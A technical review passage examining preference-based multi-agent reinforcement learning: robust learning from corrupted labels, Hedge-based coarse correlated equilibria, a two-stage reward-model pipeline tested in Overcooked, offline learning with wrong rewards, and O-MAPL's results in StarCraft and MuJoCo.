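A more serious problem is the proof's step from the chosen θ to the true rewards. The proof applies the result about small gaps to the learned policy under the true rewards, but that result holds only for the policy chosen for the same θ. The labels need to determine what agents could gain by deviating from the *learned* policy, and unilateral coverage guarantees this only for π\*. The theorem may still be true, but this step doesn't establish it. Looking for the worst θ separately for each joint policy would fix this step, but would make the computation even harder.

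### Computing a coarse correlated equilibrium

Both algorithms still score every joint policy, and computing a Nash equilibrium is hard even when the game is known. The third algorithm therefore targets a weaker solution, the coarse correlated equilibrium, in which the agents may follow a shared random signal and no agent gains by committing to a different policy before seeing the signal.

The algorithm estimates the rewards as the second algorithm does and works backwards from the last step. In each state, the agents face a one-step *stage game*, whose payoffs are the current reward plus the estimated value of what follows. They solve it by playing it for T₂ rounds. In the basic method, Hedge, each agent multiplies the probability of each action by exp(η × payoff) after every round, then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. If both cooks start out equally likely to go or wait,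 going earns 1 on average and waiting earns 0.5. With η = 0.1, each cook's probability of going rises from 0.5 to 0.512 after one round.

Optimistic Hedge also assumes that the next round will resemble the last one, so it counts the latest payoffs twice and subtracts those from the round before. This damps the cycles that agents get into when they chase each other, and the average regret (what an agent could have gained by playing one fixed action throughout) shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T₂. The usual guarantee for plain Hedge is 1/√T₂. (The printed pseudocode shows the plain updates, although the theorem needs the optimistic ones.)

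Here each agent runs two such learners. One picks the action to play, using low estimates of value, and the other picks the most tempting deviation, using high estimates. The output is the average of the joint policies over all rounds. Suppose the cooks played "cook 1 goes, cook 2 waits" in half the rounds and the reverse in the other half. Averaging the joint policies gives the shared coin toss, with 1.5 for each cook. Averaging each cook's policy separately would give two independent coin tosses and frequent collisions.

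So when the agents act, they need a shared random number to select which round's policies to use. Robots with no communication link may not have one, and then they can't carry out the plan. The equilibrium can also include signals that nobody would want to obey. If the cooks take turns 90% of the time and both go in the remaining 10%, each earns 1.35 on average. A cook who ignored the signal would earn 0.9 by always going or 0.55 by always waiting, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium, even though either cook would do better to wait whenever the signal is for both to go. The method also doesn't necessarily find the better outcomes. If both cooks start by going with probability 1/2, they always make identical updates, so with small steps they drift to going with probability 2/3, which earns each of them only 2/3.

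Giving up the search has another cost, which the proof overlooks. The search avoided policies whose deviations were missing from the data, but Hedge has no such preference. Consider this game, where the first number is agent 1's reward:

| | Agent 2 plays x | Agent 2 plays y | Agent 2 plays z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays A** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays B** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 2 (never recorded) |

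The data cover the equilibrium (A, x) and every deviation from it. But if the random starting policies favour B and y, the agents can settle on (B, y), because (B, z) is not in the data and its low estimate makes z look bad. Agent 2 could gain 1 by switching to z, and more data of the same kind won't reveal this. The proof treats low regret as if it minimised the estimated gap over all joint policies, but low regret only means that each agent plays well against what the others do. Uniform coverage removes this difficulty because no deviation is missing from the data.

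The running time is

$$(nd)^{\log(1/\varepsilon)} + (T_1 + nH)\Big(\mathrm{poly}(M, d, 1/\varepsilon) + H\,T_2 \max_i |A_i|\Big),$$

up to constants, where |Aᵢ| is the number of agent i's actions. Nika and colleagues call this quasi-polynomial. A quasi-polynomial time such as $N^{\log N}$ eventually exceeds every fixed power of N but stays far below an exponential. Here the exponent depends on the corruption. With two agents and 10 features, the first term is about a million at ε = 1% and about 10¹² at 0.01%, so cleaner data make the bound worse.

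The last term depends on each agent's own actions instead of the joint actions, which is an improvement over the search. But d, the number of features, may still grow with the number of joint actions. Eight agents with five actions each need at least 390,625 indicator features, which makes the first term about 10³⁰ even at 1% corruption, so the algorithm is practical only if a few features can describe the game.

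### The three bounds

With high probability, according to Nika and colleagues, the gaps are at most the following, up to constants and logarithms:

| Goal | Coverage | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| **Nash** | Uniform | $Hn\left(\frac{1}{k_R} + \frac{1}{k_P}\right)\varepsilon^{1-o(1)} + \frac{H^2 n\, p(d)}{k_P\sqrt{M}}$ |
| **Nash** | Unilateral | $B = \left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{k_R}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{k_P}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{T_1}}\right)\left(H^{5/2} n d^{3/4}\sqrt{\varepsilon} + \frac{H^2 n\, p(d)}{\sqrt{M}}\right)$ |
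| **Coarse correlated** | Unilateral | $B + \frac{Hn^2}{T_2}$ |

The terms with ε come from corruption, and more data does not remove them. The terms with √M are sampling error, where p(d) is an unspecified polynomial. The coefficients $k_R$ and $k_P$ measure how well the data cover rewards and transitions. In the lower two rows, they are the fraction of any single-agent deviation's spread that the data contain. T₁ is the number of gradient steps and T₂ is the number of rounds of Hedge, so more computation shrinks their terms.

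At 1% corruption, uniform coverage gives much less than the tenfold advantage of a linear rate (0.01) over a square-root rate (0.1). Its rate is ε^(1 − o(1)), which here stands for ε multiplied by exp(√log(1/ε)), and that second factor cancels most of the advantage.

| Share altered | ε | ε·exp(√log(1/ε)) | √ε | ε^(1/4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1%** | 0.01 | 0.086 | 0.1 | 0.32 |
| **0.1%** | 0.001 | 0.014 | 0.032 | 0.18 |
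| **0.01%** | 0.0001 | 0.0021 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

The other factors matter more. For two agents, 10 steps and 10 features, $H^{5/2}nd^{3/4}$ is about 3,560. If we set the constants to 1 and assume perfect coverage, the corruption term in the second row is at least 356 at 1% corruption. The largest possible gap in such a game is about 126, so the bound is vacuous.

The table also omits factors that are much larger than logarithmic. The full theorem for uniform coverage multiplies ε by $e^H$, which is about 22,000 for 10 steps. The proof for unilateral coverage hides the factor κ from the Bradley–Terry model, which is just as large when total rewards range from 0 to 10. Both factors arise because a few corrupted labels can greatly change the estimated reward gap when one trajectory is much better than the other. The theorems describe how the error scales with corruption, but they can't be used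 to judge whether a particular dataset is safe.

### Compared with one agent

Mandal and colleagues obtain almost the same rates for a single agent, including a rate of ε^(1−o(1)) under uniform coverage. Under weaker coverage, they look for the reward function that minimises the largest margin by which any policy can outperform a reference policy. This maximum margin is convex in the reward parameters, so small downhill steps lead to the minimum.

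Their first method treats an existing robust learner as a black box. It perturbs the reward at random, reruns the learner and infers the slope from the change in value. Its error scales only as ε^(1/4), and it needs on the order of 3 × 10¹² runs for 10 steps, 10 features and 1% corruption. Their second method solves the planning problem as a linear program over average features. The best policy's average features are the slope, so this method needs far fewer runs and achieves an error of order √ε, though under a different coverage condition.

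Nika and colleagues had no such method for Markov games, so they used the substitute gradient instead. They also face a harder kind of problem, because they need to *maximise* a convex function, and uphill steps can end at a local maximum that is not the global one.

### What the guarantees assume

The game must be linear in known features. Nika and colleagues explain that the usual definition of corruption for more general models relies on observed rewards, and that they know of no robust likelihood methods for preferences outside this linear family.

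The learner also has to know ε, since the trimming, the set of plausible rewards and the transition penalties all depend on it. Someone who suspects tampering is unlikely to know its extent. If the true share is higher than assumed, the guarantee no longer holds. If it is lower, the learner discards honest labels, mostly those that disagree with the estimate, and so exaggerates the leads.

The known lower bounds are linear in ε, so whether √ε is the best possible rate without uniform coverage remains open. Mandal and colleagues ran preliminary simulations in a large grid world. Nika and colleagues report no experiments and list implementing their algorithms as future work.

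## Learning a reward model first, then the policies

For its experiments, *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* replaces the algorithm that has guarantees with a simpler two-stage method. The first stage fits a reward model to the labels and uses it to estimate a reward for every recorded step. The second stage trains the policies on these estimated rewards with an offline method for cooperative games.

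### A smooth reward from the labels

Each agent i has its own neural network $\hat r_i(s, a)$, which learns from that agent's labels through the Bradley–Terry loss $L_i$. Zhang and colleagues add a penalty on sudden changes in the predicted reward from one step to the next. Up to a scaling factor, the network minimises

$$L_i + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\sum_{h=0}^{H-2} \big(\hat r_i(s_{h+1}, a_{h+1}) - \hat r_i(s_h, a_h)\big)^2\right],$$

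where the average runs over the recorded trajectories and α sets the strength of the penalty.

A four-step recording shows why the labels alone do not prevent sudden changes. A cook picks up a dish, fills it, carries it to the counter and serves the soup. The label favours this recording over one in which nothing happens and every predicted reward is zero. Here are four ways to give the better recording a total of 4:

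| Predicted rewards | Preference loss | Sum of squared changes |
|---|---|---|
| **0, 0, 0, 4** | 0.018 | 16 |
| **0, 4, 0, 0** | 0.018 | 32 |
| **0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6** | 0.018 | 0.48 |
| **1, 1, 1, 1** | 0.018 | 0 |

The preference loss is the same in every row because it depends only on the total, but the penalty gives the last row the lowest overall loss.

In Overcooked only serving earns a reward, so the first row has the shape of the true reward and the penalty pushes the model away from it. The argument for smoothing is that it makes policy learning easier. Q-learning passes value back one step at a time, and with a discount factor of 0.99, a reward that arrives 200 steps later counts for only 13% of its size. If the model spreads the same total over the whole episode, the learner gets some information at every step.

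The drawback is that every step of a good recording shares the credit, including the steps of a cook who stood still. The network receives only one state and joint action at a time, so it cannot identify which recording a step came from, but it can learn which situations are typical of good recordings. If the dataset mixes experts with beginners, the network can fit most of the labels by rewarding expert play at every step, without learning which steps produced the soups.

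### Training the policies

Before the second stage, Zhang and colleagues train another network $\hat\mu$ to imitate the recorded behaviour, so that $\hat\mu(a \mid s)$ estimates how likely the behaviour policy was to take action a in state s. The reward for training the policies is then

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \frac{\hat r(s,a) - m}{v} + \beta \log \hat\mu(a \mid s),$$

where m and v are the mean and standard deviation of the predicted rewards. They train the policies on it with VDN, which writes the team's value as a sum of one value per agent.

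Subtracting m and dividing by v fixes the level and scale of the reward, which the labels do not determine. It also gives β a similar meaning in every game. But dividing by v makes the rewards equally large whether or not the network learned anything from the labels. If the predictions vary only because of noise, standardising them turns the noise into a reward with a standard deviation of 1.

The second term is the method's version of pessimism. An action with a probability of 0.9 under the imitation model receives a penalty of about 0.1β, and one with a probability of 0.01 receives a penalty of 4.6β. With β = 1, the learned reward of the rarer action must therefore be about 4.5 standard deviations higher to make up the difference. Zhang and colleagues clip the logarithm between −10 and 1, so the penalty never exceeds 10β. When actions are discrete, as in Overcooked, the upper limit has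 no effect because the logarithm of a probability is never above 0.

This penalty differs from the one in the theory, which is larger when there is less evidence. If a state appears ten times in the data, always with the same action, that action has a probability of 1 and no penalty, although only ten recordings support it. In a state that appears 10,000 times, an action with 100 recordings has a probability of 0.01 and a penalty of 4.6β. The theory's measure for indicator features, $1/\sqrt{1+N}$, gives the opposite ranking, with an uncertainty of 0.30 for the first action and 0.10 for the second.

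The practical method also drops the other half of the surrogate gap, the high estimate of what each agent could get by deviating. VDN looks for a joint policy with a high team value and does not test whether a single agent could do better by changing its own policy. The pipeline and the guaranteed algorithm share only the preference loss and a general tendency to favour well-recorded behaviour, so the pipeline should not be regarded as an approximation of that algorithm.

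Another weakness is that the second stage treats the learned reward as fixed, so if the policies exploit an error in it, their training does not correct the reward model. *O-MAPL*, which learns from preferences in one stage, attributes unstable training to the separation of reward learning from policy learning. Standardising the rewards and clipping the penalty limit the size of the second stage's inputs but do not make the rewards more accurate.

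### What happens when the dataset changes

Zhang and colleagues tested the pipeline in Overcooked and in three particle environments, where agents move as points on a plane. Two of these are Spread, the landmark-covering task, and Tag, in which the agents chase a runner. For each environment they built four datasets of equal size from different mixtures of behaviour. The most varied, called diversified, combines expert and weaker play, and the least varied contains only expert play.

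In Overcooked, the average return was 238.89 with the diversified dataset, 221.80 and 35.26 with the two intermediate mixtures, and 3.36 with experts only. At 20 points per soup, that is a drop from about twelve soups per episode to about one every six episodes. The datasets are the same size, so the amount of data cannot explain the drop, and the experts-only dataset contains the most expert play. In Spread, however, the choice of mixture made hardly any difference.

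The Overcooked results agree with the theory's requirement of unilateral coverage. But adding weaker play to a dataset changes more than its coverage.

Mixing skill levels also makes the labels more informative. Two recordings by experts who serve about twelve soups each have nearly the same total, so the reward model can learn little about good play from comparing them. It can learn much more from comparing an expert with a beginner. A reward model trained only on expert data could therefore be worse even if coverage didn't matter in the second stage.

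Variety also affects the penalty. Ordinary offline Q-learning uses rewards only at recorded steps. If all the recordings come from experts who act alike, every recorded action has a probability near 1 and a penalty near 0. The actions the experts never took have no recorded step at which a penalty could apply, so their values depend on how the network extrapolates. Weaker players take some of these actions, so the penalty can lower those actions' values. Suppose half of the players in some state are experts who always choose the same action, and half choose at random among all six. The expert action then has a probability of 0.58 and each of the others 0.08. The penalty on each of the others is therefore larger by β log 7, or about 1.9β, regardless of the reward.

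This last explanation resembles unilateral coverage, since both require the data to contain the deviations. In the theory, the learner rejects deviations because they earn less, but here it may reject them only because they are rare. That would be a mistake if most of the players were bad.

The Spread results are harder to interpret. Expert recordings may be sufficient there, or the return may barely depend on what the learner does. An experiment with more agents suggests the second explanation, at least for large teams. With seven agents, the trained policies had an average return of −25.48, worse than the −23.62 from random play, so these returns are poor evidence about coverage, whichever dataset was used.

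### Returns and Nash gaps

The experiments measure returns, not the Nash gaps that the theory bounds. In a cooperative game with n agents, though, an average return within x of the highest possible implies a Nash gap of at most nx. Twelve soups, for a return of 240, may be about the most that the two cooks can serve in 400 steps. If so, the policies trained on diversified data, whose average return is 238.89, have a gap of at most 2 × (240 − 238.89), or about 2.2.

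A team that earns 3.36, however, could be far from an equilibrium or in a bad one, so the low returns do not show that the Nash gap grew as the theory predicts. In Tag, where the runner's interests oppose the chasers', even a high return may only mean that the other side plays badly.

The researchers could estimate the Nash gap without much difficulty, because they have simulators for these environments. They could freeze every policy but one, train the remaining agent online with the true reward, record how much its return improves, and repeat this for each agent. The sum of the improvements would be a lower bound on the gap, since training might miss the best response. Running this test in a game where the agents' interests partly conflict would check the theory much more directly than measuring returns in Overcooked.

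### How much the reward matters in the pipeline

Runs that vary α and β give the clearest evidence about the pipeline's parts. In Overcooked, the cooks earned nothing with β = 0 and 240 with the largest β that Zhang and colleagues tried, slightly more than in the main results.

One would expect the zero from extrapolation error, and VDN might have failed in the same way with the true reward. The 240 is harder to reconcile with the claim that the agents learn from preferences. As β grows, the learned reward makes up less of the total, and the learner increasingly favours the behaviour that the imitation model predicts with the highest probability. The learned reward can still decide between actions that are about equally common, so this run does not prove that the labels were useless, but it suggests that a run without them might have scored nearly as well.

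Smoothing seems to matter less. Removing it did not lower the returns in Tag or Overcooked, although the paper presents it as a way to improve reward learning. This is not surprising for Overcooked, because its true reward consists of isolated spikes.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the learned rewards with the true ones and found an error of about 2 in Overcooked. How bad that is depends on the scale of the rewards. If both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, their mean squared difference is 2(1 − ρ), where ρ is their correlation, so an error of 2 would mean that they are uncorrelated.

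Even then, the learned reward could be useful. Suppose that half of the recordings contain twelve soups and half contain none, and that a reward model ranks them perfectly but spreads each total evenly over the 400 steps. The true reward arrives at only 3% of the steps in a twelve-soup recording, so the correlation is about 0.12 and the error is about 1.75. A model that had learned nothing about the game would have an error of 2. The more relevant measure is how often the model correctly ranks pairs of recordings it did not train on.

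### When a wrong reward is good enough

Offline learning with a single agent often succeeds even when the reward contains no information. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, replaced all the rewards in standard offline datasets with zeros or another constant. On many of these datasets, the agents did at least as well as with the true rewards. An earlier version of the work, *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021), reported the same result. A preference method can therefore score well on such a dataset without a good reward model.

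Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, explain how this can happen. In their simplest example, an agent moves through a grid where touching a key earns +1 and touching lava earns −1. Recordings stop early if the agent touches the lava. The key's square is a final state, where the agent can stay for ever. A pessimistic learner assumes the worst about anything beyond the end of a recording, so it tries to stay where the data continue. It can do that indefinitely only on the key's square, so it goes there even if every reward in the data is zero, random or the negative of the true one. Behaviour cloning fails on the same data because it also copies the bad recordings.

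In general, Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately solves a constrained problem:

$$\max_\pi V_{\tilde r}^{\pi} \quad \text{such that } \pi \text{ never leaves the data},$$

where $\tilde r$ is the reward it was given, right or wrong. They call the tendency to stay within the data a survival instinct. If every policy that stays within the data is good, the reward hardly matters. If some of those policies are bad, the reward has to separate them from the good ones. Learning can thus succeed either because the reward is correct or because the data leave few ways to go wrong.

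Their experiments involved about 16,000 training runs with five algorithms. For two of the simulated robots, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker, an episode ends when the robot falls. In most of these robots' datasets, longer recordings have higher returns, and on several of those datasets the two algorithms with provable pessimism usually learned well from wrong rewards. But Conservative Q-learning almost completely failed with wrong rewards on the walker's datasets, so the effect depends on the algorithm as well as the data.

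Episodes with the third robot, a running "half-cheetah", always last 1,000 steps. For this robot, wrong rewards mostly gave results no better than behaviour cloning. On a mixture of medium and expert recordings, performance declined as the reward moved further from the true one. The hopper and the walker also needed better rewards when the recordings came from many different policies, because a policy could then stay within the data in many ways.

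Every Overcooked episode lasts 400 steps, so, as with the half-cheetah, a pessimistic learner can't tell good play from bad by how long it continues. That leaves only the benefit of copying good behaviour, which should be greatest when all the recordings come from experts. In Li and colleagues' experiments, all five algorithms reached expert level with wrong rewards on the expert datasets for the walker and the half-cheetah.

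This makes the score of 3.36 in Overcooked puzzling. If pessimism had kept the cooks close to the experts, they should have scored well even with a useless reward model. The reward model alone is therefore unlikely to explain the score, and the second stage probably failed to keep the cooks within the data. The penalty is a plausible reason, because it is nearly constant on expert recordings and does not apply to actions the experts never took. The method in the grid example avoids this problem by starting every value at its lowest possible level and raising it only where there is evidence.

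Li and colleagues warn that broad data, by contrast, can make a learner more sensitive to errors in the reward, even though such data raise the best performance it could reach with a correct reward. Unilateral coverage requires this kind of breadth. If the data include a cook who blocks the serving counter, the learner can block the counter and still stay within the data, so it needs some other reason not to. In the diversified run, that reason could have come from the labels or from the penalty on rare actions, and we can't determine which from the returns alone.

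Other multi-agent work suggests that the reward can matter. In one StarCraft battle, ICQ did well with the true rewards but failed with rewards that Kou and colleagues fitted to team labels, even though it imitates only recorded actions. The fitted rewards worked better on a few other datasets, so the need for an accurate reward evidently varies by dataset, and researchers have to test for it each time.

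### Controls that would separate the explanations

Four comparisons on the same datasets would show how much the preferences contribute:

| Control | What changes | What it would mean if the score stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| **Behaviour cloning** | The agents imitate the recordings | Imitation is enough |
| **Constant reward** | Only the penalty on rare actions remains | Avoiding rare actions is enough |
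| **Shuffled labels** | The labels no longer match the recordings | The content of the labels makes no difference |
| **True reward** | The game's own rewards replace the learned ones | Errors in the reward model do no harm on this dataset |

Behaviour cloning would take almost no extra work, because the pipeline already trains an imitation model. For the constant reward, the standardised term has to be set to zero by hand, because a constant's standard deviation is zero and can't be used as a divisor. Shuffling the labels is a stricter test than a constant reward. It keeps the network, the smoothing and the standardisation in place, so it also detects any benefit from adding a varied but meaningless reward.

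Training the policies on the game's own rewards would help locate failures. If the cooks still earned about 3 from expert recordings, the fault would be in the second stage, whereas a score of 240 would point to the reward model. Equal scores with the learned and true rewards are less informative, because a constant reward might do just as well. They count in favour of the reward model only on datasets where the constant reward does clearly worse.

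Li and colleagues recommend running such tests as a matter of course, with a negated reward as well, and combine the results into a score for the dataset:

$$\text{estimated bias} = \frac{J^*}{\max\{J^* - \min(J_{\text{zero}}, J_{\text{random}}, J_{\text{negated}}),\, 0\}}.$$

Here J\* is an estimate of the best possible return, and the other terms are the returns after training on each wrong reward. In Overcooked with J\* = 240, if the worst of the three wrong rewards gave a return of 200, the score would be 240/40 = 6. If it gave a return of 0, meaning no soups, the score would be 1, and success on that dataset would be good evidence for the reward model. In Spread, where returns are negative, the scale would first have to be shifted.

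A more demanding test is to ask for behaviour that the recordings don't already favour. Shin and colleagues did this with a simulated robot that had only ever moved between random points in a maze. A person compared short segments and preferred those that fitted a counter-clockwise circuit. The robot learned to circle the maze indefinitely, although no recording contained a full circuit. Neither imitation nor a constant reward could have singled out this behaviour, so the information must have come from the preferences. Shin and colleagues say such tests are possible with recordings of highly variable behaviour or recordings from several tasks. An equivalent test in Overcooked could use recordings in which either cook sometimes serves the soup, and label them twice, once favouring cook 2 as the server and once favouring cook 1. If the trained cooks switched roles when the labels changed,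 imitation could not explain the switch.

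## Learning policies directly from preferences

A two-stage method fits a reward model and then freezes it, so the model's errors carry over into the policy stage. The stages also have different objectives. If the reward model overrates a move that appears in one of 1,000 recordings, correcting the error would barely improve its predictions of the labels, which are all the first stage optimizes. But the second stage looks for the highest predicted reward, so it may select that move as the best one available.

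Some methods therefore avoid a separate reward model. *O-MAPL*, which Bui, Mai and Nguyen presented at ICML 2025, fits a value function to preference labels. It builds on inverse preference learning (IPL), which Hejna and Sadigh developed for a single agent.

### Turning a value function into a reward

The derivation starts from a version of reinforcement learning that charges the team for departing from the recorded behaviour μ:

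$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\left(r(s_t,a_t) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t \mid s_t)}\right)\right].$$

With this charge, the value of a state is a "soft" maximum over the recorded actions, and the best policy has a simple formula:

$$V(s) = \beta \log \sum_a \mu(a\mid s)\, e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}, \qquad \pi^*(a\mid s) = \mu(a\mid s)\, e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\beta}.$$

If a state has two equally common actions worth 0 and 10, V is 9.3 when β = 1, and the best policy almost always takes the better action. When β = 10, V is 6.2 and the best policy takes the better action 73% of the time. An unrecorded action has μ = 0, so the policy never takes it.

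As in ordinary Q-learning, the value of an action is its reward plus the discounted value of what follows. Moving the last term to the other side gives the *inverse Bellman relation*:

$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')].$$

Suppose there is no discounting and each state has only one recorded action, so V equals Q. If carrying a finished soup to the counter has a value of 20 and leads to a state worth 20, its reward must be 0. If serving the soup has a value of 20 and ends the episode, its reward must be 20. For a given μ and β, Q-functions and reward functions correspond one-to-one.

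The right-hand side can therefore replace the reward in the Bradley–Terry model. Writing $R_Q(s,a)$ for it, the probability that the team's label favours τ becomes

$$P(o = +1) = \sigma\left(\sum_{(s,a)\in\tau} R_Q(s,a) - \sum_{(s,a)\in\tau'} R_Q(s,a)\right).$$

The learner looks for the Q that makes the recorded labels most probable. This gives it Q and V directly, so it needs no further reinforcement learning to get a policy. The division of credit among steps is still as uncertain as before, because every reward function that fits the labels equally well has a Q that also fits them equally well.

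In practice, the loss uses the recorded next state instead of the average over next states, which distorts the inferred rewards when the environment is random. Suppose an action earns nothing itself and leads to a final reward of 10 or 0 with equal probability, so Q = 5. If the final reward is 10, the inferred rewards are 5 − 10 = −5 and then 10. If it is 0, they are 5 − 0 = 5 and then 0. Both totals are 5, so the model predicts that a rater is equally likely to prefer either recording, although a rater who judges by total reward would favour the one that ends with 10.

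A regularising term keeps the inferred rewards from growing without limit. (As printed, it is R − R²/2, which pulls the reward of every step towards 1. In a battle that lasts up to 36 steps, however, the inferred totals average 4.8 for preferred recordings and −4.5 for the others. The experiments probably used a different form or weight.)

### Dividing the team's value among the agents

The team's Q has too many joint actions to learn directly, so O-MAPL uses value decomposition. Each agent has its own functions $q_i$ and $v_i$ of what it observes, and a linear mixer combines them:

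$$Q_{\text{tot}} = \sum_i w_i\, q_i(z_i, a_i) + b, \qquad V_{\text{tot}} = \sum_i w'_i\, v_i(z_i) + b'.$$

The weights are never negative. Training repeats three updates:

1. Adjust the $q_i$ and the mixer to make the labels more probable.
2. Adjust the $v_i$ so that $V_{\text{tot}}$ approaches the soft value of $Q_{\text{tot}}$.
3. Train each agent's policy to imitate its recorded actions, with more weight on actions that were good for the team.

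The second update minimises the average of $e^x - x - 1$ over the recorded steps, where $x = (Q_{\text{tot}} - V_{\text{tot}})/\beta$. Setting the derivative with respect to $V_{\text{tot}}$ to zero shows that the minimiser is exactly the soft value. The update uses only recorded actions, so it doesn't need a sum over all joint actions. However, the loss is 16.1 for a recorded action whose value is $3\beta$ above $V_{\text{tot}}$ and only 2.05 for one $3\beta$ below, so an overestimate of $Q_{\text{tot}}$ pulls $V_{\text{tot}}$ up strongly.

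For the third update, agent i maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mu}\left[e^{(Q_{\text{tot}}(s,a)-V_{\text{tot}}(s))/\beta} \log \pi_i(a_i\mid z_i)\right].$$

The weight depends on the joint action, so an agent imitates its own move more strongly when the whole team did well. O-MAPL removes the frozen reward model, but errors in the values can still reach the policies. If $Q_{\text{tot}}$ overrates a recorded action, the agents copy it too often, and their training does not correct the value because the policies have no effect on the other two updates.

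### Convexity and its limits

Bui and colleagues choose a linear mixer partly because it makes the training objectives well behaved. With the other quantities fixed, the likelihood is concave in the $q_i$ and the loss for V is convex in the $v_i$. A concave function has no local maximum that falls short of the global one, so climbing uphill cannot get stuck, and the same holds for going downhill on a convex function. A mixer with two layers loses this property. (The counterexample for V supposedly uses the common ReLU activation, but its formula belongs to a different activation, under which it is valid. With ReLU, the same example is convex, although setting $Q_{\text{tot}}$ to 1 instead of 0 repairs it.)

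The paper concludes that this "guarantees unique convergence", which is too strong. The likelihood is concave in the weights and in the $q_i$ separately, but not in both together. With one agent and a target of $wq = 1$, $(w, q) = (2, 0.5)$ and $(0.5, 2)$ both fit perfectly, but their midpoint gives $wq \approx 1.56$. The target for V also changes with Q, and if we substitute the soft value into the likelihood, the result is generally not concave even in Q. The $q_i$ and $v_i$ are also neural networks, and the objective is not concave in their parameters.

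A better reason to choose a linear mixer is that it is less prone to overfitting.

*Local–global consistency* means that the policies the agents learn separately also solve the team's imitation problem when combined. It holds if the agents choose independently, because the logarithm of the joint probability is then the sum of the agents' log-probabilities, so the team's objective splits into one problem per agent. This works for any mixer, but the result is the best joint policy only among those in which the agents choose independently.

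### When recorded actions are correlated

Two agents can each go left or right. Let $Q_{\text{tot}} = q_1 + q_2$, where each $q_i$ is 1 for right and 0 for left, and let β = 1. If the behaviour policy treats the agents independently, μ is a product and the team's soft value splits into a sum:

$$\log \sum_{a_1,a_2} \mu_1(a_1)\mu_2(a_2)\, e^{q_1(a_1)+q_2(a_2)} = \log\sum_{a_1}\mu_1(a_1)e^{q_1(a_1)} + \log\sum_{a_2}\mu_2(a_2)e^{q_2(a_2)}.$$

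If the actions are correlated, μ is not a product and this step fails. In every row below, each agent goes right half the time, so the sum of the individual soft values stays the same.

| Recorded behaviour | Both left | Both right | Different | Team's soft value | Sum of individual values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Independent** | 25% | 25% | 50% | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| **Always the same** | 50% | 50% | 0% | 1.43 | 1.24 |
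| **Always different** | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1.00 | 1.24 |
| **Two skill levels mixed** | 41% | 41% | 18% | 1.37 | 1.24 |

In the last row, half of the recordings come from a pair of agents that each go right 90% of the time, and half from a pair that each go right 10% of the time. The agents act independently within each pair, but in the combined data one agent's action helps predict the other's. O-MAPL's datasets also combine recordings of different quality, so its theorem about the individual policies, which assumes independence, probably does not apply to its experiments.

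In a single state, the learner can still raise $v_1$ and $v_2$ until they add up to 1.43. They are then no longer the soft values of $q_1$ and $q_2$. If each agent used the formula for π\* to compute its policy from its own $q$ and $v$, its probabilities would add up to 0.91 instead of 1. Weighted imitation always produces valid probabilities.

It does not solve the coordination problem, though. In the second row, the best joint policy has both agents go right 88% of the time and both go left 12% of the time. Each agent imitates these proportions separately, so the two choose different directions 21% of the time, which never happens in the recordings. If left and right were equally good, the agents would do so half the time, as in the mismatched-action example with recorded rewards. Local–global consistency holds in both cases.

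The implementation also departs from the theory by making the mixer's weights and constants depend on all agents' observations and, for Q, on the joint action. The constant b could then represent any team value by itself, so the decomposition does not really restrict $Q_{\text{tot}}$.

Bui and colleagues also claim that each agent's policy depends on the other agents' value functions through a correction factor, which helps with credit assignment. Under the theorem's assumptions, the other agents' terms cancel, leaving

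$$\pi_i(a_i\mid z_i) = \frac{\mu_i(a_i \mid z_i)\, e^{w_i q_i(z_i,a_i)/\beta}}{\sum_{a'} \mu_i(a'\mid z_i)\, e^{w_i q_i(z_i,a')/\beta}}.$$

The other agents matter only because they influence $q_i$ and $w_i$ during training.

### Results in StarCraft and with simulated robots

Bui and colleagues tested O-MAPL on 19 StarCraft battles, with 2,000 labelled pairs of recordings each, and on three robots from multi-agent MuJoCo, with 1,000 pairs each. Several agents share control of each robot. A rule labelled the recording from the higher-quality dataset as the better one. For StarCraft, the language model GPT-4o also labelled the pairs by comparing summaries of the final health and deaths on each side. Labelling all 38,000 pairs this way cost about $43.

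The four baselines are behaviour cloning of the preferred recordings, IPL applied to each agent independently, IPL with a plain VDN sum in place of the mixer, and a two-stage method that fits a reward model and then trains with OMIGA. The table gives win rates in percent for StarCraft and returns for the robots, all with rule-based labels. Protoss and Zerg are StarCraft factions.

| Task | O-MAPL | Two-stage | IPL with VDN | Independent IPL | Behaviour cloning |
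|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2 against 64** | 74.4 ± 24.7 | 63.5 ± 24.0 | 71.1 ± 22.0 | 60.4 ± 24.7 | 59.6 ± 25.0 |
| **6 against 8** | 4.5 ± 11.0 | 1.6 ± 6.8 | 2.5 ± 7.6 | 0.2 ± 2.2 | 0.6 ± 3.8 |
| **Corridor** | 93.2 ± 13.5 | 49.0 ± 22.8 | 93.9 ± 11.6 | 89.8 ± 15.4 | 89.3 ± 15.5 |
| **Protoss, 5 against 5** | 54.3 ± 24.2 | 49.0 ± 28.2 | 54.5 ± 25.9 | 31.4 ± 25.2 | 38.1 ± 24.2 |
| **Zerg, 20 against 20** | 24.8 ± 20.8 | 5.7 ± 10.9 | 22.5 ± 21.4 | 11.1 ± 16.2 | 19.9 ± 21.0 |
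| **Mean of all 19 battles** | 35.1 | 24.4 | 32.5 | 22.8 | 25.8 |
| **Hopper** | 1,114 ± 154 | 890 ± 89 | 847 ± 65 | 782 ± 82 | 808 ± 39 |
| **Ant** | 1,406 ± 164 | 1,334 ± 151 | 1,376 ± 142 | 1,312 ± 156 | 1,304 ± 122 |
| **Half-cheetah** | 4,382 ± 190 | 4,234 ± 303 | 4,288 ± 273 | 4,029 ± 430 | 4,120 ± 351 |

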